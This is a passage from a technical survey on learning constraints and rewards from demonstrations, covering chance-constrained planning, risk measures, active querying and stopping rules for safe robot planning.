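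If the posterior is right, limiting the violation probability itself most directly matches what a user wants. This limit accepts the estate road because it accounts for the shared rule. It can still rule out every route. In the example with two gaps, one of which is blocked, choosing either gap has a violation probability of 0.5. No route is left there because of real uncertainty about which gap is blocked, not because of a loose bound or too many samples.

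### Why the violation probability is hard to plan for

With additive costs, a planner can compare two paths when they meet at a crossing. Whatever follows adds the same amount to both, so the planner can keep the path with the lower cost so far and discard the other. Discarding paths this way makes ordinary route planning fast, but it fails for violations.

Suppose a plan may break at most 50 of 1,000 sampled constraints. Two paths meet at a crossing, the first having broken 30 and the second 40. The only street onward breaks 25. If the second path has already broken all 25 of these and the first has broken none of them, the second stays at 40 and passes, while the first reaches 55 and fails. The planner therefore has to track which constraints each path has broken, not just how many.

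The planner can give each sample a yes/no variable that records whether the plan may violate it, and allow at most 50 yeses. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 samples out of 1,000. A mixed-integer solver, which handles problems with yes/no variables, can exclude many of these combinations without checking them, but the general problem is NP-hard. If outcomes are certain and there are few candidate routes, the planner can count the violations on each one. The search becomes hard when the planner must construct the routes itself.

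### Random outcomes and unknown constraints

Some methods that plan cautiously under learned constraints address randomness in the total cost rather than uncertainty about the constraints. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Liu (2024) limit a risk measure of the total cost, such as its CVaR. The cost varies with the starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment. Such a limit would rule out the policy that strands the electric car on one trip in ten, even though the car's average energy use is within the battery's capacity.

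This is harder to compute than BROIL's CVaR because the variable u holds averages over trajectories, so it doesn't show how a policy's total cost varies from one trajectory to another. Brown, Niekum and Petrik report that an earlier method for random outcomes took two hours on a grid about the size of the one BROIL solved in two minutes. Xu and Liu instead train a network to estimate the quantiles of the total cost.

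Their method also accounts for uncertainty about the constraint, but only while it learns the cost function. It measures this uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and checking how much the predictions change, then generates extra trajectories to fill gaps in the training data. During planning, the risk measure covers only random outcomes. Suppose the network assigns a cost of 0.04 to an uncertain cell, and a route is certain to cross it once. The total cost is always 0.04, and so is its CVaR, so the uncertainty about the cell leads to no extra caution. Xu and Liu report higher rewards and fewer violations than earlier methods in environments with random outcomes, the setting their risk measure addresses.

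*DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) learns from demonstrations of several tasks, because demonstrations of one task tend to make everything unexplored look unsafe. Its "constraint distribution" describes how the risk of incurring costs varies, and a user can adjust the CVaR level to make the policy more or less cautious in a new task. This helps when the demonstrators differed in how much risk they took. Yoo and Seo report that *DIAL* had better safety and success rates than the methods they compared it with. However, the constraint distribution is not a posterior over constraints, because it stays wide if the costs really vary, while a posterior narrows as evidence accumulates.

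BICRL produces a posterior over constraints, and any of the four rules could use its samples. But Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute their safer policies to more accurate inference, which is a separate benefit from planning across the whole posterior.

### Chance-constrained planning from demonstrations

Chou and colleagues (2020) plan directly with a constraint posterior. They look for the trajectory that minimizes the planning objective while having at least a 1 − ε probability of being safe, a requirement called a chance constraint. Each hypothesis in their posterior is a list of box edges.

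The planner searches for a trajectory together with a few regions in the space of possible edges, so it doesn't have to choose among individual samples. The trajectory must be safe under every hypothesis in these regions, and the regions must contain at least 1 − ε of the posterior probability. For the drone flying over an obstacle between 1 and 2 metres high, with a uniform prior on the height, one region from 1 to 1.95 metres is enough for a 95% guarantee.

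Chou and colleagues prove that any solution meets the chance constraint. The solution may not be optimal, because the planner considers only box-shaped regions of hypotheses. The problem still contains yes/no choices, but not one for every posterior sample. If no trajectory meets the chosen limit, a variant of the program finds the smallest ε for which one exists.

For more complicated constraints, planning again uses samples from the posterior. The planners either minimise the number of broken constraints or penalise each path segment according to its risk, but neither kind guarantees that the resulting path meets the risk limit.

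The robot also updates its posterior as it moves. In a simulated maze, a quadrotor had five demonstrations that revealed obstacles but little about their size, and its sensor could see two metres. Chou and colleagues compared the total control effort, averaged over mazes drawn from the posterior, with that of two other planners:

| Planner | Control effort |
|---|---|
| Weighs cost against the probability of safety | 1.28 |
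| Avoids everything that might be forbidden | 6.29 |
| Assumes that unknown areas are free | 5.51 |

The most cautious planner used nearly five times as much effort as the first. The optimistic planner did almost as badly, because it explored a passage that the demonstrations suggested was a dead end. As in the payload experiment, the test assumed the posterior was right.

Another experiment gave the posterior a model that was too simple, with the planner representing a shelf as one box. A robot arm moving around the shelf bumped into a second object. No single box was consistent with both the demonstrations and the contact, so the method added another box and planned again. The arm moved through a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and box model and 143.31 for the optimistic planner. Learning by contact is acceptable for a slow arm near a shelf, but not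 when a single violation would be disastrous.

The number of yes/no choices grows with the number of boxes, and the planning time can grow exponentially. In their 2021 work, Chou and colleagues therefore replaced the boxes with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Here the function is the constraint, and values above zero mark forbidden states. The demonstrations show some points where the constraint must be exactly zero, because the demonstrator would otherwise have taken a better path. They often also show the direction of the boundary at those points.

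The planner grows a tree of possible trajectories from the starting point. Before adding a point, it computes the probability that every point on the path from the start to that point is safe, and it adds the point only if this joint probability is at least 1 − δ. The Gaussian process supplies the correlations between neighbouring points, so the planner doesn't have to treat them as independent. Finding the best trajectory is the hardest part of the search, so the planner accepts any trajectory that reaches the goal within the limit.

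With the required probability set at 0.9, planning took three minutes on average for a simulated car on hilly ground and 90 seconds for a quadrotor near a tree-shaped obstacle. Computing joint probabilities took about half of the car's planning time. Chou and colleagues display five plans for the car and six for this quadrotor, and all eleven satisfied the true constraints. Eleven plans are too few to check the stated probability, since eleven independent plans with a 10% risk each would all be safe 31% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the true constraint is a draw from the Gaussian process. This is a strong assumption for obstacles with sharp corners, because the process they used favours smooth functions.

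## Choosing queries and deciding when demonstrations suffice

When no route meets the risk limit, a learner can ask for more evidence. In active learning, the learner chooses the next question, and a posterior helps it choose by showing what is still uncertain.

### Asking where the reward samples disagree

Asking about the most uncertain part of the reward can waste questions. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a state with only one available action. Every reward function leads to the same behaviour there, so the expert's answer carries no information. They therefore measure uncertainty about the expert's actions:

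1. Sample N rewards from the posterior and compute the policy πᵢ that each implies.
2. For each state x and action a, sort the N probabilities πᵢ(x, a) into K equal bins between 0 and 1. Let μ_xa(k) be the share in bin k.
3. Average the entropy of these shares over the actions: H(x) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ_xa(k) log μ_xa(k).
4. Ask the expert what to do in the state with the highest H(x), add the answer to the data and start again.

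Suppose half of the sampled rewards make the commuter almost certain to take the motorway and the other half make the commuter almost certain to take the back road. With two bins, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. If every sampled reward gives the motorway a probability of 0.5, the entropy is zero. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but an answer can separate the rewards only in the first case.

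In simulations, the method generally needed less data to learn the reward. It has to sample the posterior again after every answer, so Lopes and colleagues also propose a version that needs less computation, which finds the most likely reward and samples only near it. That version can miss other likely rewards when the posterior has several peaks.

### Critiques of whole trajectories

People may find it hard to name the best action in a single state without context. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about driving, where actions follow one another so quickly that a whole trajectory is more natural to provide. Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, show people a trajectory and ask them to mark where it changes from good to bad, so a few marks label every action. If p is the softmax probability of an action under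 some reward, a "good" label has likelihood p and a "bad" label has likelihood 1 − p.

Their algorithm, ARC, chooses the trajectory by its expected information gain. For one action, this is

P(good) · KL(good) + P(bad) · KL(bad)

where each KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior after that label and the current one. The weights are needed because a label that contradicts a 99% belief would change the posterior a lot but is unlikely to occur. ARC draws candidate trajectories from the best policies for sampled rewards, which keeps them purposeful enough for a person to judge. It then adds up the gains along each one, discounting later steps because their estimates rest on guesses about earlier labels.

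Cui and Niekum tested ARC on random 8-by-8 grids with simulated experts, who needed two marks on average for a trajectory of eight actions. The method of Lopes and colleagues, which received the best action in eight states per round, reduced policy loss faster at first, but ARC slowly caught up. When each mark or demonstrated action counted as one unit of effort, ARC did better than both that method and randomly chosen trajectories. Because the experts were simulated, the test did not measure whether a mark takes a person as little effort as naming an action. ARC also needs a lot of computation because it runs MCMC twice for every action in every candidate trajectory.

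In one 5-by-5 grid, Cui and Niekum recorded both the entropy of the reward posterior and the policy loss:

| Queries answered | Entropy | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231.6 | 32% |
| 2 | 159.9 | 28% |
| 3 | 151.7 | 24% |
| 4 | 150.4 | 0% |

The second answer reduced entropy the most but lowered the loss by only four points, while the fourth barely reduced entropy but eliminated the loss. This is only one example, but it shows why a learner that needs a good policy may do better to track loss than entropy.

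### Stopping when the loss bound is low enough

Trinh and colleagues use the bound on normalised loss as a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the robot finds the best policy for the MAP reward and computes a 95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR of that policy's loss. It stops asking for demonstrations once the bound is at or below a threshold ε. With ε = 0.3, the policy may lose at most 30% of what a random policy would lose.

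They compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The second holds back some of the demonstrations and stops when the policy agrees with all of them. The tests covered a grid, a driving task, a moon landing and a robot avoiding lava. In the grid and driving tasks, the loss bound almost always correctly identified when the demonstrations were sufficient, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than checking against a held-back set. Waiting for a stable policy needed slightly fewer still but was much less accurate, since a policy can also stay the same when successive demonstrations repeat the same information. In the other two tasks, the loss bound needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

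Eleven people then taught the robot themselves, with ε = 0.3. The table gives the average share of states in which they had to demonstrate an action:

| Stopping rule | Grid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Loss bound | 22% | 25% |
| Stable policy | 45% | 69% |
| Held-back demonstrations | 64% | 60% |

Participants also gave the loss-bound policies the highest average ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant. The loss-bound method needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than in simulation, probably because people chose informative examples while the simulated teacher picked states at random. In a further simulation, the robot chose the states itself, requesting demonstrations where its policy had the highest VaR bound on loss. This reduced the number of states needed by about 13%.

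The 95% confidence applies to a single check, so a robot that checks after every demonstration has many chances to stop too early. If the true VaR stays just above the threshold, each check with fresh samples has nearly a 5% chance of producing a bound below it. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one such error approaches 40%. Drawing more samples limits this problem to VaRs very close to the threshold.

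### One-sided evidence about constraints

A demonstration can move a reward posterior in either direction. With β = 0.2, one morning's drive on the back road favours a toll cost of 20 over 0 by about 7.4 to 1, and one on the motorway favours 0 over 20 by the same ratio.

If the demonstrator never breaks a hard constraint, one visit to a cell proves that the cell is permitted, but avoiding the cell is evidence of a ban only to the extent that it was worth visiting. In the three-route example, cell c lies on route C, the worst route. One trip by route C would reduce the probability that c is forbidden to zero. Trips by route B raise it slowly, from 0.529 after one trip to 0.562 after two and 0.781 after ten, and it takes 24 trips to pass 0.95.

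One reliable answer to "is c allowed?" settles the matter. Even if 5% of answers are wrong, a "no" after the first trip raises the probability to 0.955 and a "yes" lowers it to 0.056. A "no" of this quality is worth about 23 further trips by B. The learner can also request a trip between other points, chosen so that the route through c would be the best one if c were allowed. The next table compares these options after the first trip, assuming that the route through c is then 2 units better than the only alternative:

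| Request | Possible probabilities that c is forbidden | Expected information about c |
|---|---|---|
| Another trip between the same points | 0.56, 0.51 or 0 | 0.06 bits |
| A trip for which c would be useful | 0.90 or 0 | 0.73 bits |
| A reliable answer about c | 1 or 0 | 1.00 bit |

Qiu and colleagues choose start and goal points in this way. Their algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the demonstrations, uses its posterior over the constraint to select the next start and goal, and adds the resulting demonstration to the data. The method suits constraints that a person can follow but would struggle to describe, such as how close a robot arm may come to a shelf.

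### Which constraint to ask about

Papadimitriou and colleagues name active learning as one of the main advantages of BICRL's constraint posterior. The simplest rule is to ask about the cell whose probability is closest to 0.5. In the three-route example, that cell is c, where an answer gives 1 bit of information, compared with 0.5 bits for a.

For the current task, however, the answer about c is useless because the learner already has route B, which is permitted and better than C. Cell a has an 11% chance of being permitted, and if it is, the learner can switch to route A and gain 2 units of return. Asking about a is therefore worth 0.22 units on average. The two criteria lead to different questions, as they may with rewards, but here the more informative question has no value until the task changes.

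Papadimitriou and Brown suggest a query rule that also uses their preference margins, which indicate how severe each constraint is. With such a rule, the learner could ask first about a possible constraint whose violation would be serious, even when its probability is further from 0.5 than that of other candidates.

The best question also depends on how the prohibitions are correlated. In the example of the two motorway segments, the commuter's behaviour shows that at least one segment is forbidden but not which, so asking about one nearly settles both. If the commuter says that the first segment is allowed, the second must be forbidden. If the first is forbidden, the probability that the second is also forbidden falls back to its prior of 1%.

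The posterior mean, which Subramanian and colleagues criticise as a basis for safety, is also a poor guide for choosing queries. If the unknown is the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe, a mean of 0.5 could reflect a lack of evidence or a hundred evenly divided judgements. Another judgement would be informative in the first case but would add almost no information in the second.

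### Stopping while a constraint is still unknown

The stopping rule of Trinh and colleagues would end the questions early if applied to constraints. After two trips by B, the probability that a is permitted is only 1.6%, so the 0.95-VaR of route B's loss is zero. The probability that route B violates a constraint is also zero, because the traveller has used it. Both figures meet any limit a user could set, but the probability that c is forbidden is still 56.2%.

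The bound is correct for this task, and a learner that will always use route B can safely stop. If roadworks later close B, though, the remaining routes, A and C, are forbidden with probabilities 0.984 and 0.562, so a planner with a 5% limit on violations has no acceptable route.

The same problem can arise with rewards, since a demonstrator may never encounter a feature that matters in the next task. But fixing the scale of the weights limits how much a policy can lose from that feature, while the loss from violating a hard constraint has no such limit. Demonstrations of rewards also tend to be more informative about options nearly as good as the chosen one, which a learner is likely to need if its first choice becomes unavailable. In the three-route example, C is the only remaining alternative, and the traveller's trips provide little information about it.

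A safer rule would have the learner check the loss and the violation probability for every task it may face. If those tasks include "B is closed", the learner would ask about c while the traveller is still available to answer. If nobody can list the tasks in advance, the learner can keep the full posterior, recompute both figures whenever the task changes and ask again if necessary. The MAP estimate alone is not enough, because it does not show that c is in doubt.

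### Exploration with sample guarantees

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) studies a learner that does not know how the environment behaves and can learn about a state only by visiting it. At each state it visits, it observes an expert action and the result of its own action. It aims to estimate the set of cost functions that explain the expert's policy with as few prohibitions as possible.

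Their first algorithm, BEAR, keeps an upper bound on the error in the estimated cost of each state–action pair. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. BEAR plans a policy that maximises reward, using these bounds as the rewards, so the learner travels towards pairs it has seldom tried. Their second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal, meaning those whose estimated cost is close to the lowest possible and whose estimated reward is high enough.

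BEAR reaches an accuracy ε with high probability after at most about

σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) samples

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and constants and logarithmic factors are left out. The factor σ grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with the inverse of the smallest non-zero difference in nominal value between an action and the expert's choice. For 49 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest difference of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 24 trillion. PCSE's bound is never larger and can be smaller when forbidden actions are clearly more costly than permitted ones.

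The experiments used four grids and a continuous maze. In the grids, where 5% of actions were random, the researchers compared BEAR and PCSE with four standard exploration strategies. They measured reward, cost and the overlap between inferred and true constraints. PCSE needed the fewest samples, but all six ended with similar performance.

In two of the four grids, the overlap never reached 100%. The missing constraints did not affect the expert's best behaviour, so the method did not need them to explain the demonstrations. The sample guarantee covers only the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the expert's behaviour, which leaves these constraints out. In the three-route example, that set is {a} for a traveller who always takes the best permitted route, so the method would treat c as permitted however many samples it collected. Yue, Li and Liu leave the transfer of inferred constraints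 to new environments for future work.

Exploration can also break the constraint that the learner is trying to infer. PCSE limits the estimated cost of its exploring policies, but the limit includes an allowance of four times the current error bound. With γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1, the allowance starts at 40, while no policy can have a total cost above 10, so at first the limit excludes no policies. Violations do no harm in a simulated grid, but where a single violation is serious, asking the demonstrator is a safer way to get the same information.
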